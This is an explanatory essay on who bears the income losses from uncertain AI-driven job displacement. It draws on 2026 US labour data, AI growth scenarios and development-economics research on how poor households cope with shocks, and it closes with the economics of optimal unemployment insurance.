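# Who bears the losses from uncertain AI job disruption, and how they can be protected

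## Income shocks, insurance and uncertainty about AI

An income shock is a sudden change, usually a fall, in what a household earns. Economists have studied such falls for decades, often among farming families in poor countries, where a failed harvest can wipe out most of a year's income and neither an insurer nor the state makes up the loss. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem for people who live on wages. It may take over much or little paid work, and nobody can say with confidence which. Governments can still find out in advance which households could get through the loss of a job.

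Suppose Ana and Joe answer customers' calls for the same company. Each takes home $3,000 a month and spends all of it. The company installs a chatbot and dismisses both on the same day. Either would need six months to find an equally good job. Ana has $18,000 in savings and qualifies for an unemployment benefit of $1,500 a month. During her search, the benefit replaces $9,000 of her $18,000 in lost wages, and she draws the other $9,000 from savings. She keeps paying for her rent and her children's schooling as before, and starts the new job with half her savings left. Joe has no savings and no benefit. In the second month he sells his car for less than it is worth, and he borrows to pay the rent. Without a car he can reach fewer employers, so in the third month he takes a job near home at $2,400 a month. He earns $600 a month less than before for as long as he stays in that job, and he also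 has to repay the debt.

Ana and Joe both lost their jobs through displacement, meaning that their employers no longer needed a person to do the work. Ana's bank balance is a buffer, meaning savings or other assets that a household can turn into cash quickly without a large loss. Her benefit has a replacement rate of 50%, the share of her former earnings that it pays. The buffer and the benefit allowed consumption smoothing, which means keeping spending steady while income changes. Joe suffered an uninsured shock, a loss of income that no insurance policy, public benefit or reliable private arrangement covers. He fell back on coping strategies, the things a household does after a loss, such as spending savings, borrowing, selling assets, working more or taking children out of school. His worst was selling his car, because he used it to earn his living.

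### Four properties that decide which protection can work

A savings account would have been enough for Joe, but it would not be enough for everyone or every loss. Which protection works depends on how large the loss is, how long it lasts, how many people it hits at once and whether anyone knows how likely it is.

Insurance is most useful for losses too large to cover from savings. A household does best to pay for a broken washing machine itself, since an insurer's paperwork could cost as much as the repair. Hardly anyone has enough savings to replace a burned-down house, so most owners buy insurance. By the same reasoning, savings are the better way to cover a month without pay, and insurance is the better way to cover a year. But insuring against long unemployment has a drawback that fire insurance mostly lacks, because jobless people have some control over how long they are out of work.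 Being insured may lead them to search longer for a job, for example. Economists call such changes in behaviour moral hazard, and they are the usual reason why benefits replace only part of a wage.

A waiter who breaks a wrist may lose two months' tips, but this loss is temporary because his income soon returns to its old level. A pianist who develops arthritis may have a lasting loss, with lower income for years. Savings or a loan can carry the waiter through, but they would only postpone the pianist's financial trouble, and a loan would make it worse. Lasting losses can also be larger than they look. Ana, who earned $3,000 a month, lost $18,000 in six months without wages, but a new job that paid 20% less for fifteen years would cost her $108,000. Ordinary unemployment benefits would cover none of that second loss because she would have a job. Wage insurance is designed to cover part of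 the gap between an old wage and a lower new one.

An idiosyncratic shock, such as a car theft, hits one household and leaves its neighbours able to help, whereas a common shock, such as a flood, hits most households in a place, trade or network at once. Suppose a fund insures 1,000 workers who each have a 5% chance of losing their job in any year. If the losses are independent, the fund will receive an average of 50 claims a year, and between about 36 and 64 in nineteen years out of twenty. If all the jobs depend on one factory, which has a 5% chance of closing, the average is still 50, but the fund receives either no claims or 1,000. Reserves for 70 claims would nearly always cover the independent losses but would be far too small if the factory closed. Only someone outside the group, usually a government that can borrow, can cover the losses in that year.

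In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. One of his examples of risk was a champagne maker whose bottles sometimes burst. Nobody can tell which bottles will burst, but the share that does hardly changes, so the maker treats breakage as a cost of business. By uncertainty, Knight meant cases too unlike any others for anyone to build up such a record. For example, a couple opening the first restaurant in a new town have no record from which to work out their chances. The present-day term is deep uncertainty, which means that people can list the possible outcomes but have no agreed probabilities for them.

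To set a price, an insurer needs to estimate how likely losses are. If 5% of people lose $20,000 each year, cover costs $1,000 per person before expenses. If the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the right price could be anywhere from $200 to $4,000, and an insurer that charges $1,000 may go bankrupt. A government can act without a forecast by using a trigger, a measured event that automatically starts a payment or rule. Triggers carry basis risk, the chance that a trigger fails to fire for someone who has suffered the loss or fires for someone who has not.

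### From small gains to collapsing wages

Published scenarios for AI range from a productivity gain that few people would notice to a fall in wages of almost two thirds. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) is at the cautious end. It treats the economy as a list of tasks. AI performs some of them outright and helps people with others. As long as AI's benefit comes from savings on individual tasks, the economy-wide gain equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. With about 4.6% of tasks affected within ten years and savings of about 14%, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital together) rises by about 0.66% over the decade.

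That estimate measures output, not displacement, and a small total gain is compatible with heavy losses for the people who do the affected tasks. It also depends on estimates of what AI could do and how much it could save when Acemoglu was writing, and those estimates change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that AI's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024.

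Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens if AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to perform every task that humans can. They too divide work into small tasks, and they rank the tasks by the computing power a machine needs for each. People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. Output requires every task, so people earn good wages as long as they are scarce in the tasks that only they can do.

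Wages then depend on how fast automation crowds workers into a shrinking set of human-only tasks and how fast investment adds machines, which raises demand for those tasks. With K units of capital and L of labour, labour stays scarce while the automated share of tasks is below K/(K + L). Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 61% of tasks automated, K = 4.6 and L = 1, so the limit is 82% if capital stays constant. Beyond the limit, people compete with machines for the same work, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. The wage is about 1.40 at the starting values and 0.50 after the drop.

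| Scenario | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI cuts costs on a small share of tasks over ten years | Productivity rises by less than 1% in a decade; no figure for job losses |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some tasks always remain | Output grows about 2% a year and wages keep rising |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; output growth reaches 18% a year |
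| Korinek and Suh, aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Korinek and Suh, bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Wages collapse early and start to recover around year 9 |

Nobody in these simulations is unemployed. A single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so when its wage collapses, it still lives off the soaring return on that capital. Joe owns no capital, so he would keep his job but have only the collapsed wage to live on.

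The optimistic scenario is also fragile. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, and give it a 10% share of output, wages under business as usual peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25. Other changes help workers. Automating research would raise wages along with the rest of the economy, and a society could keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs for people, perhaps including those of priests and judges. Slowing automation on the way to AGI would also bring workers significant gains, but the lost output would grow over time. Economists who favour pacing, meaning policies that slow or phase the adoption of automation, have to weigh workers' gains against that lost output.

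The range has not narrowed much since. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that policy has to be able to adapt because the same four simulations diverge so sharply. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, cites both Acemoglu's paper and Korinek and Suh's in its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) to show how far apart economists' models are. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments respond to AI, so its proposals need to be read with that in mind. It says it cannot predict with confidence what AI will be able to do even a few years from now.

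### What the labour market showed in 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000, and unemployment was 4.0%, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). Neither figure is evidence of mass displacement. A monthly change in payrolls has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so a loss of 6,000 can't be distinguished from no change. Unemployment had fallen from 4.5% a year earlier.

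But the unemployment rate fell because the labour force shrank. It lost about 178,000 people in November and a million over the year, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Apart from people on temporary layoff, the Bureau counts as unemployed only those who have no work, are available for it and have actively looked in the past four weeks. In October another 6.0 million people wanted a job but did not meet that definition. An ageing population and lower immigration explain at least some of the fall in the labour force, so that fall does not measure AI's effect either.

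Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not forecast job loss, since a firm whose staff work faster may hire more people or fewer. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

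Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but they do not claim that AI caused the gap. It halves to 9 points once they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. With all their controls it is 8 points with a standard error of 5.7, too imprecise to rule out zero. Education may be a rival explanation, or it may be part of how AI affects employment, if AI is best at what courses teach. The gap is also wider in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the exposed occupations had already diverged from the rest around the pandemic. The best evidence for AI as a cause is that the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI complements the worker. High interest rates would not produce that pattern.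 SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the US and the UK, starting in 2022.

In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Economists at the French Treasury think that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because firms' use of it is recent and modest, though they see a slowdown in the employment of young workers. Genre and Parpais report that in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

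These findings could all be correct. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11% fall in employment in those two groups cuts the age group's employment by about 6% and total employment by at most about 0.6%. Spread over 43 months, that is far too little to show in a monthly national figure. The Canadian result could fit with the Stanford one for another reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed young workers with unexposed ones, so their estimate excludes a slump that hits both equally. A study of why youth hiring as a whole has fallen may find that such a slump explains most of the decline. The French managers were talking about the next three years.

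The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI is another measure, but a doubtful one. The French Treasury warns that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies made for other reasons. A count of these announcements therefore includes some cuts unrelated to AI, and it leaves out jobs that firms stop filling without announcing it.

### The people who never got the job

That omission matters because the gap among young Americans opened through hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that separations, the rate at which people leave or lose their jobs, fell among young workers, at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Suppose the call centre keeps Ana and Joe but stops replacing people who leave. Lena, a 23-year-old college graduate, applies and hears nothing. She has lost income she would otherwise have had, but she appears in no count of layoffs because nobody dismissed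 her, and a benefit based on past earnings pays her nothing because she has none.

In October 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 778,000 unemployed people looking for their first job, 11% of all the unemployed. Among graduates aged 20 to 24, the unemployment rate was 7.8% in August, up from 5.4% in April, according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The series is not seasonally adjusted and new graduates start looking for work in summer, so the rise is weak evidence about AI's effect.

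Lena may lose valuable experience as well as wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge people learn from textbooks more easily than the tacit knowledge they gain through years of practice. If they are right, she is missing the practice that would have given her the tacit knowledge that now seems to protect her older colleagues.

Slow hiring also hurts people who already have work. A jobless person with a 25% chance of finding a job each month searches for four months on average. If the chance falls to 15%, the average search takes nearly seven months. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, described the American labour market after the November figures as "low hire, low fire". In such a market few people lose their jobs, but those who do need a bigger financial buffer than before.

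### AI as a shock at the end of 2026

So far, the losses look large for a small group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment has come through employment rather than base pay, so the typical person affected has no job in the field, while others keep working at their old salaries. The harm depends on the worker's adaptive capacity, which is how well they could get through a job loss given their savings, transferable skills, age and local job market. Researchers measure it separately from exposure to AI, and highly exposed workers do not always have low adaptive capacity.

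There is almost no evidence about how long AI job disruption would last, because ChatGPT is only four years old. Korinek and Suh's simulations include one collapse that starts to reverse after nine years and another that never does. Anthropic argues that a temporary shock calls for support that governments withdraw as hiring recovers, while a lasting one calls for permanent arrangements. It adds that some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one by tying income more closely to having a job.

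The shock is concentrated in a narrow age group at present. Within a trade, though, it looks like a common shock, since every call centre can buy the same chatbot. Ana's former colleagues, who might have lent her money or told her about a vacancy, could well be out of work in the same year. A mutual fund for call-centre staff would then receive nearly all its claims at once, as the factory fund did.

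Forecasters more or less agree about 2027. The three forecasts Carbonaro cites range from 31,000 to 137,000 new American jobs a month, with unemployment between 4.1% and 4.5%. That agreement disappears further out. The two AGI scenarios span the 5 to 20 years that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. A worker who is 45 would have a ruined career at the early end of that range and a nearly finished one at the late end. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they do not know whether even the trend in their own data will speed up, settle or reverse. This is deep uncertainty in the strict sense, so insurers cannot set an ordinary premium.

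Anthropic instead proposes that governments prepare while unemployment is around 5% and expand unemployment insurance when the rate nears 10%. This trigger requires no forecast, but the basis risk is considerable because the unemployment rate misses some losses. If Lena gives up looking for work, she no longer counts as unemployed, and Joe counts as employed in his $2,400 job. Anthropic also advises governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income. They would need to, because in Korinek and Suh's simulations the wage falls by almost two thirds while everyone is still at work.

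## How poor households cope without insurance

Farming families in poor countries often lose income, and they have developed many ways to get through it. *Income risk, coping strategies and safety nets* (Dercon, 2000) reviews the research on these methods for the World Bank's *World Development Report*. Households choose safer work in advance, save, exchange gifts and loans, sell what they own, work longer hours and send someone away to earn. The order varies, but they tend to leave the most damaging steps, such as selling a plough, until last.

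### Choosing safer work

A family that could not get through a bad harvest avoids crops that might fail. Sweet potatoes earn little but carry little risk. Dercon found that in Tanzania, households with an average holding of livestock planted sweet potatoes on a 20% smaller share of their land than households with no animals to sell in an emergency. The wealthiest households' crops earned 25% more per adult than those of the poorest fifth. Poor families in effect pay for insurance every year, because they give up that income in good years as well as bad ones.

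Poor households could also reduce their risk by combining several kinds of work, but the better kinds cost more to start. In Ethiopia, a family could begin making charcoal or collecting dung for fuel with $3 or less, but earned little from either. Opening a shop or trading in livestock took $45 to $80, when the average adult's yearly income was below $200.

### Saving for a bad year

A family with savings can afford to take more risk. Angus Deaton's 1991 model, which Dercon summarises, describes how a household saves when it cannot borrow. The household earns an uncertain income and can put money aside at a safe interest rate, r. It discounts the future at a rate, δ, that is higher than r, so it would save nothing if its income were steady. Uncertainty gives it a reason to save, because a dollar is worth most in a year when the family is hungry. Let v′(c) stand for the value of one more dollar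 to a household that spends c, A for its savings and y for this year's income. The household then chooses its spending so that

v′(c) = the larger of v′(A + y) and (1 + r)/(1 + δ) × the expected v′(c) next year.

In a good year, a poor household saves until a dollar kept is worth as much as a dollar spent. After a bad harvest, even its last dollar may be worth more spent than kept, in which case it spends everything it has and would borrow if it could. A small buffer of savings that fills and empties quickly is enough for most bad years, but several in a row will exhaust it.

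Dercon used a similar model to work out how much savings are worth. His imaginary household lives for 20 years, starts with nothing and usually earns between 40 and 60 a year. If it had no way to save, it would give up 19.8% of an average year's income to be rid of the risk. If it could save at a safe 5% return, it would give up 6.4%, about two-thirds less.

City workers rely on savings too. Shukla (2025), in *Urban Insurance & Informal Networks*, surveyed 150 manufacturing workers in Kampala, Uganda. More than 60% had suffered a shock in the past month, and 90% relied on savings to cope. Many hoped to work for themselves, and each emergency used up money they could have put into a business.

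### Gifts and loans

Neighbours can share a loss so that the family that suffered it bears only a small part. Suppose ten farms each normally harvest 100 sacks of grain and one loses half its crop. If the village pools the harvest and shares it equally, each family eats 95 sacks, so the unlucky family loses five sacks instead of 50. The amount each family eats then depends only on the village average, not on whose crop failed.

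Townsend (1994), in *Risk and Insurance in Village India*, turned this into a test. He used records of about 40 households in each of three poor villages in southern India between 1975 and 1984. Leaving out an adjustment for the make-up of the household, his equation was

household consumption = a constant + β × average village consumption + ζ × the household's own income + error.

With full insurance, β is 1 and ζ is 0, so a household's consumption rises and falls with the village's, regardless of its own luck. If there is no insurance and every household lives on what it earns, ζ is 1.

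Townsend statistically rejected full insurance, but the villages came surprisingly close to it. When he pooled the households, ζ was never above 0.14 for total income or crop profits, and its median was 0.05. A family that lost 100 rupees therefore typically cut its consumption by about 5 rupees more than its neighbours. Income from wages, crafts and animals had a higher ζ, with a median of 0.11 and a maximum of 0.50. Landless families appeared less well protected than farmers in all three villages, most clearly in Aurepalle. This result is less certain than the others because Townsend found a different pattern when he analysed households individually, and he claims it for only one village in his abstract.

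The test is a limited guide to displacement because it holds average village consumption constant, so a village where everyone goes hungry together passes. Townsend also notes that his ten years of data were relatively free of drought, with big droughts just before and after. The test also doesn't show how villagers kept up their consumption when their incomes fell. Dercon cites work on India that puts gifts and transfers at less than 10% of a typical income loss, so savings and credit probably covered much of the loss.

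Shukla ran similar tests on national surveys of Ghana and Uganda and also rejected full insurance. When a city household's income fell by 10%, its consumption fell by only 0.1% to 0.5%. Households may be less protected than this suggests, because errors in reported income push such estimates towards zero. Shukla had to measure family business income by gross takings because the surveys did not record costs consistently.

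Several things could keep households in a village from fully insuring each other. A family with a good harvest may refuse to pay, a family that is sure of help may work less (moral hazard), or a family may hide its income to claim help it doesn't need. In *Distinguishing barriers to insurance in Thai villages*, Kinnan (2011) separates these explanations by testing whether a household's past income helps forecast its consumption once its past consumption is known. If refusal or moral hazard is the obstacle, past income adds nothing, because past consumption already reflects everything in the household's history that matters. Past income does improve the forecast if households hide income, because a village then has to discourage false claims by giving people who report a bad year some help now and less later, which appeals only to those in real need. In seven years of monthly data from rural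 Thailand, past income improved the forecast, and neither refusal nor moral hazard could fully account for the pattern.

Dercon reports that Christopher Udry found villagers in northern Nigeria built insurance into their loans. Repayment depended on the luck of both borrower and lender. Suppose Musa lends Bala $100. If Bala's crop fails, he might repay $80, and if Musa's fails, Bala might repay $120. Each is insuring the other, but neither can help if both crops fail.

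No court enforces these arrangements, so each member has to find it worthwhile to keep paying. Suppose a neighbour asks a lucky farmer for $50. If the farmer refuses, he keeps the $50 but loses all future help. If belonging to the group is worth $20 a year to him and he expects to stay for ten years, refusing would lose him $200, so he pays. If he expects to leave in two years, refusing would lose him only $40, so he keeps the money. Mutual help works best among people who deal with each other often, expect to go on doing so and rarely suffer losses at the same time. A savings account can weaken it because a member who can protect himself has less to fear from exclusion, and a public benefit could have the same effect.

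### Selling animals and other assets

Economists disagree about whether poor families sell livestock to get through bad years. Mark Rosenzweig and Kenneth Wolpin found in 1993 that Indian farmers sold bullocks to keep up their consumption. The farmers needed the bullocks for ploughing, so the sales made their farms less productive. Families that could not borrow owned, on average, half as many bullocks as would have been best for the farm. A worker who sells the car he uses to get to work makes the same kind of sacrifice.

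Later studies of West Africa found something different. Kazianga and Udry (2005), in *Consumption Smoothing*, studied about 25 households in each of six villages in Burkina Faso from 1981 to 1985, during some of the worst drought years on record. They used rainfall to separate bad luck from other causes of low income. A dry year harms fields on high ground more than low-lying ones, so families in the same village lost different amounts depending on where their plots lay.

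When a household's income changed temporarily, its consumption changed by about 55% as much, and poor families were hit harder than richer ones. Kazianga and Udry inferred what families ate in the early years from their harvests, sales and stocks, but the effect was even larger in the later years, when surveyors recorded consumption directly. Households still owned livestock in 91% of the cases where their consumption fell. A fifth of the people got 1,770 kilocalories or less per adult a day, against a recommended 2,850. If all these families had sold their animals to buy food, their average intake would have been 3,300 kilocalories.

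Of the possible reasons families kept their animals, the one Kazianga and Udry could not rule out is fear of worse to come. A family that eats its breeding herd this year has no protection next year. Families whose land exposed them to larger swings in income also saved more, although Kazianga and Udry call that result preliminary. Animal prices fall in a drought, when everyone is selling, and rise afterwards, when herds are small, but this doesn't explain why families with the worst harvests sold no more animals than others in the same village, who faced the same prices. The difficulty of selling part of an animal doesn't explain most cases either, because in about 80% of the cases where consumption fell unexpectedly, the family owned an animal worth less than the shortfall.

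Both sides of the dispute could be right about the places they studied, since Indian bullocks pulled ploughs while West African farmers kept animals mostly to sell. The Indian villages also had a fairly ordinary decade, and people may sell an animal in an ordinary bad year but keep it in a catastrophe. The Indian finding is itself open to question, because Dercon cites work by Lim and Townsend suggesting that families there relied mainly on stored crops. Stored grain also accounted for most of the limited consumption smoothing in Burkina Faso, mainly among richer households.

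Even a family willing to sell its assets depends on the price it can get. During the Ethiopian famine of 1984–85, food became three times as expensive relative to livestock, so selling an animal paid for only a third of the usual amount of food. Dercon simulated how much such price changes weaken the protection savings provide, comparing a safe asset with assets whose price typically varies by about 20%.

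| What happens to the asset's price | Share of the cost of risk that saving removes |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 68% |
| It varies, but independently of income | 50% |
| It tends to fall when income falls (correlation 0.5) | 16% |
| It moves exactly with income (correlation 1) | Almost none |
| It tends to rise when income falls (correlation −0.5) | All of it |

If the household can buy and sell only in large units worth a fifth of a year's income, such as a poor farmer's cow, the 16% falls to 4%.

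### Working more and moving away

When one household in the Indian villages suffered a loss, its members mainly responded by working more, according to research by Anjini Kochar that Dercon cites. In Burkina Faso hardly anyone hired farm workers, so people worked longer on their own land in bad years. They could earn little elsewhere because a drought also hurts anyone who sells to farmers. On the country's Mossi Plateau, for instance, most local non-farm income came from brewing sorghum beer, which depends on the sorghum harvest.

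Migration helps households during a drought because the migrant may work somewhere the drought has not reached. Reardon, Matlon and Delgado (1988), in *Coping with Household-level Food Insecurity in Drought-affected Areas of Burkina Faso*, compared a village on the plateau with one in the drier Sahel after the rains failed in 1984. In each, about 95% of households harvested too little to feed themselves, but 80% of the Sahelian households ate adequately for most of the year, compared with 30% on the plateau. The typical Sahelian household got 23% of its income from work outside the region, much of it in mines and on plantations, including some in coastal countries that the drought had affected much less. It also had far more income from livestock and from trade in goods such as cola nuts, which did not depend on the local harvest. Because the study covers only two villages and one year, Reardon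 and colleagues present these results as hypotheses.

Migrants face risks of their own. In 1985 the government suspended housing rents in the capital, Ouagadougou. Builders stopped putting up houses, and Sahelian migrants lost the construction work they had depended on.

Most families in a severe famine end up eating less. Dercon used a survey of 520 households in six Ethiopian villages about the worst period of the mid-1980s. In five of the villages, at least 89% of households had cut back on food, and in the sixth, 52% had. The share that had migrated ranged from 1% to 21% across the villages.

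### How much of a loss these strategies cover

Dercon writes that Indonesian households could use these strategies to protect themselves against about 70% of small, frequent health shocks but only 30% of rare ones with serious long-term effects. The original study, Gertler and Gruber's *Insuring Consumption Against Illness* (2002), classified illnesses by how far they limited what a person could physically do, and its percentages are shares of the cost of an illness. Gertler and Gruber's own summary gives 70% for moderate illnesses and 27% for severe ones, but according to IDP's *How can we reduce the impact of serious illnesses on household consumption?*, the published article gives 71% and 38%. In either case, families covered a much smaller share of the cost of severe illness. *Consumption Vulnerability to Prolonged Illness* (2015) found that adult illness still cut food consumption substantially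 in rural Indonesia, despite health reforms.

Dercon also reports that transfers after the 1984 drought covered only 3% of the poorest Sahelian households' losses. This figure is unconfirmed, because it is not in the article he appears to cite, by Reardon and colleagues. That article compares transfers with income, and does so for the largest group of households in each village. Gifts from other villagers made up 1.7% of income in the Sahelian village and 0.8% in the plateau village. Money from relatives and others outside the region added 1.9% and 6.8%, respectively. Help from neighbours was therefore very small, and Kazianga and Udry likewise found almost no sharing of risk within the villages they studied.

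### Why some shocks defeat every strategy

In Townsend's Indian villages, there was usually a neighbour who could help, because most swings in income hit households individually. By one estimate that Dercon cites, 75% to 96% of the variation in household income was specific to individual households, though that figure includes errors in the data. But during the drought in Burkina Faso, village-wide swings in income were about twice as large as individual ones in most villages. When a shock hits a whole village, everyone asks for help at once, and the price of what they sell and the demand for their labour also fall.

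Repeated shocks can exhaust a buffer that would have covered one. By 1984 the households that Reardon and colleagues studied had lived through five years of poor rain and had used up most of their grain stores. Similarly, Ana's first search for work took half of her buffer. A second search of the same length would take the rest, and if she lost her job a third time she would be in Joe's position.

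Not knowing the odds of a loss makes it hard to prepare for one. Deaton's household knows how often bad years come, so it can decide how much to save. The farmers in Burkina Faso had a similar advantage, because rainfall had dropped to a lower average in the late 1960s and they had lived with the new pattern for more than a decade by the time of the survey. Workers exposed to AI have no such record. Someone with a 1% chance of displacement each year has about a 10% chance of losing a job at least once in ten years, while someone with a 20% chance each year has an 89% chance. The first person has little reason to keep half a year's wages in the bank, and the second should probably keep more. A farmer also knows that sweet potatoes are a safe crop, but a call-centre worker who wants a safer trade has to guess which trades AI won't disrupt.

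People who think they are safe may see no reason to share risks. In Shukla's study of workers in Kampala, those who felt confident of finding another job were very unlikely to want unemployment insurance.

### Losing a whole trade

If chatbots replaced nearly all call-centre staff within two years, the workers' losses could last longer than a farmer's losses from drought. In Burkina Faso, apart from a drop in rainfall in the 1960s, bad years showed no tendency to follow one another, so after a drought a farmer could expect better weather and still knew how to farm. A displaced call-centre worker might never be paid for her old skills again, and savings would only support her while she retrained. In the standard theory of saving, a household with a lasting loss should cut its spending by about the same amount, and the farmers in Burkina Faso could not keep their spending steady even through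 temporary losses.

Bank savings would hold up best, because a chatbot does not change what a dollar buys. Gifts and loans would continue only if they came from people in other lines of work. According to research by Rosenzweig, poor Indian families deliberately marry daughters into distant villages, where the weather is different. A husband who is a nurse would give a call-centre worker similar protection, but a husband who works in the same call centre would not. Former colleagues with money to spare would have less reason to share it, because they would no longer expect to work together, and that expectation is why a farmer hands over $50. Moving to another city would help much less than it helped the Sahelian migrants, because the worker would also have to change trade.

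How much a family could raise by selling its assets would depend on who was buying. Joe's car would probably keep its value, since nurses and plumbers buy cars too. A house in a town that depended on its call centre might lose value, because many owners would want to sell just as buyers left. House prices in Indonesia and other Asian economies collapsed in the crisis of the late 1990s. Rich countries have wider asset markets than an Ethiopian village, so most price falls would be smaller than those of 1984. But the row in Dercon's table where price and income fall together describes such a town fairly well. Shares in companies that profit from automation might rise as incomes fell, but few poor households own any.

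Extra work would fail for a similar reason. A single dismissed worker can usually find a job in a shop or a warehouse. If 500 people lose their jobs in a town with 50 such openings a month, they will need ten months to all find work, even if nobody else applies. Ana could wait that long if her benefit lasted, but Joe ran out of money in the second month. With so many applicants, employers could also offer less than the $2,400 a month that Joe settled for. Pay might then fall for the people who already worked in those shops and warehouses, even though AI had not directly affected their jobs.

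## Measuring what coping costs a household

Spending figures do not show how a family kept its spending up after losing income. If one family draws on savings and another takes a daughter out of school, both may go on eating as before. This limits what can be concluded from Townsend's study of Indian farmers, who cut their consumption only slightly when their own incomes fell. Many economists took results like his to mean that poor families were already well protected, and that public insurance would mostly replace help they got elsewhere.

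### The same fall in food, reached by different means

*Income Risk and the Benefits of Social Insurance* (Chetty and Looney, 2005) compares how households' food consumption changes in Indonesia and the United States when the head of the household becomes unemployed. American unemployment insurance replaced about half of most workers' wages, and Indonesia had no formal unemployment insurance. The paper uses surveys that return to the same families, with yearly American data from 1980 to 1993 and Indonesian interviews in 1993, 1997 and 2000. Among households whose head had a job at one interview, it compares the growth in food consumption of those whose head still had work at the next interview with that of those whose head did not.

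In Indonesia, the median household's food consumption grew by 67% if the head kept working and by 56% if the head did not, a gap of 11 points. Both figures are in rupiah and reflect high inflation. In the United States, it grew by 8.5% if the head kept working and fell by 1.5% if the head did not, a gap of 10 points. Food consumption might have grown more slowly anyway in households that lose jobs, so Chetty and Looney also looked only at households that lost a job exactly once, comparing those out of work now with those that lost a job at another time. The fall associated with job loss was again about 10% in both countries.

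The comparison is rough because the Indonesian interviews were three or four years apart and did not always distinguish unemployment from retirement. But the American fall is larger when measured over three years, so matching the intervals would not make Indonesian families look worse protected. Indonesian families did as well as American families even though only the Americans had unemployment benefits. Chetty and Finkelstein write in *Social Insurance* that Jonathan Gruber's estimates imply American food consumption would fall by 24% without those benefits, though his estimate of how much they help is imprecise.

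They made other sacrifices to cope. Among households that had been spending on children's education, those whose head became unemployed were 13 percentage points more likely to stop entirely, or 9 points after adjusting for family characteristics. Where only the head had been earning, another member was 17 points more likely to start work if the head became unemployed, or 15 after the same adjustment. Food already took nearly 70% of the average Indonesian budget, compared with 20% in the United States, and households without farmers cut their consumption of staples such as rice and cassava by 12%.

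American families coped in less harmful ways. Chetty and Looney cite research by Susan Dynarski and Gruber, who found that for each dollar of lost earnings, benefits replaced 15 cents, lower taxes 26 to 35 cents and savings 25 to 40 cents. Other research found that the spouses of Americans who lost their jobs did not, on average, work more.

Causation might run the other way in some of the Indonesian cases, because a father may stop working once his last child has finished school. Chetty and Looney acknowledge this and point to studies of the 1998 Asian financial crisis that handled the problem better and found similar cuts in schooling.

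### What one more dollar of insurance is worth

Economists can estimate the value of insurance using the Baily-Chetty condition. Martin Baily derived the rule for a simple case in 1978, and Chetty (2006), in *A general formula for the optimal level of social insurance*, showed that nearly the same rule holds when people can also save, borrow, send a spouse to work or buy private insurance.

Let v′(c) again stand for the value of one more dollar to a household that spends c. Insurance takes a dollar from the household while it is working and returns it when it is out of work and spends less. The gain, as a share of what the dollar was worth in the good time, is

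gain = [v′(spending while unemployed) − v′(spending while working)] / v′(spending while working).

Nobody can observe v′ directly. But a household's coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how fast v′ rises as spending falls. If γ is 2, a 1% fall in spending makes a dollar worth about 2% more. The gain is therefore roughly

gain ≈ γ × proportional fall in spending.

The cost comes from moral hazard. Suppose a 10% rise in benefits lengthens the time people spend out of work by 5%. Economists write this as an elasticity, ε, of 0.5. An extra dollar of benefit then costs the fund about $1.50, because people also claim for longer. They pay contributions for less time as well, so the extra cost is ε divided by e, the share of time people spend in work. The best level of benefit is the one at which

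γ × proportional fall in spending = ε / e.

If the left side is larger, benefits are too low.

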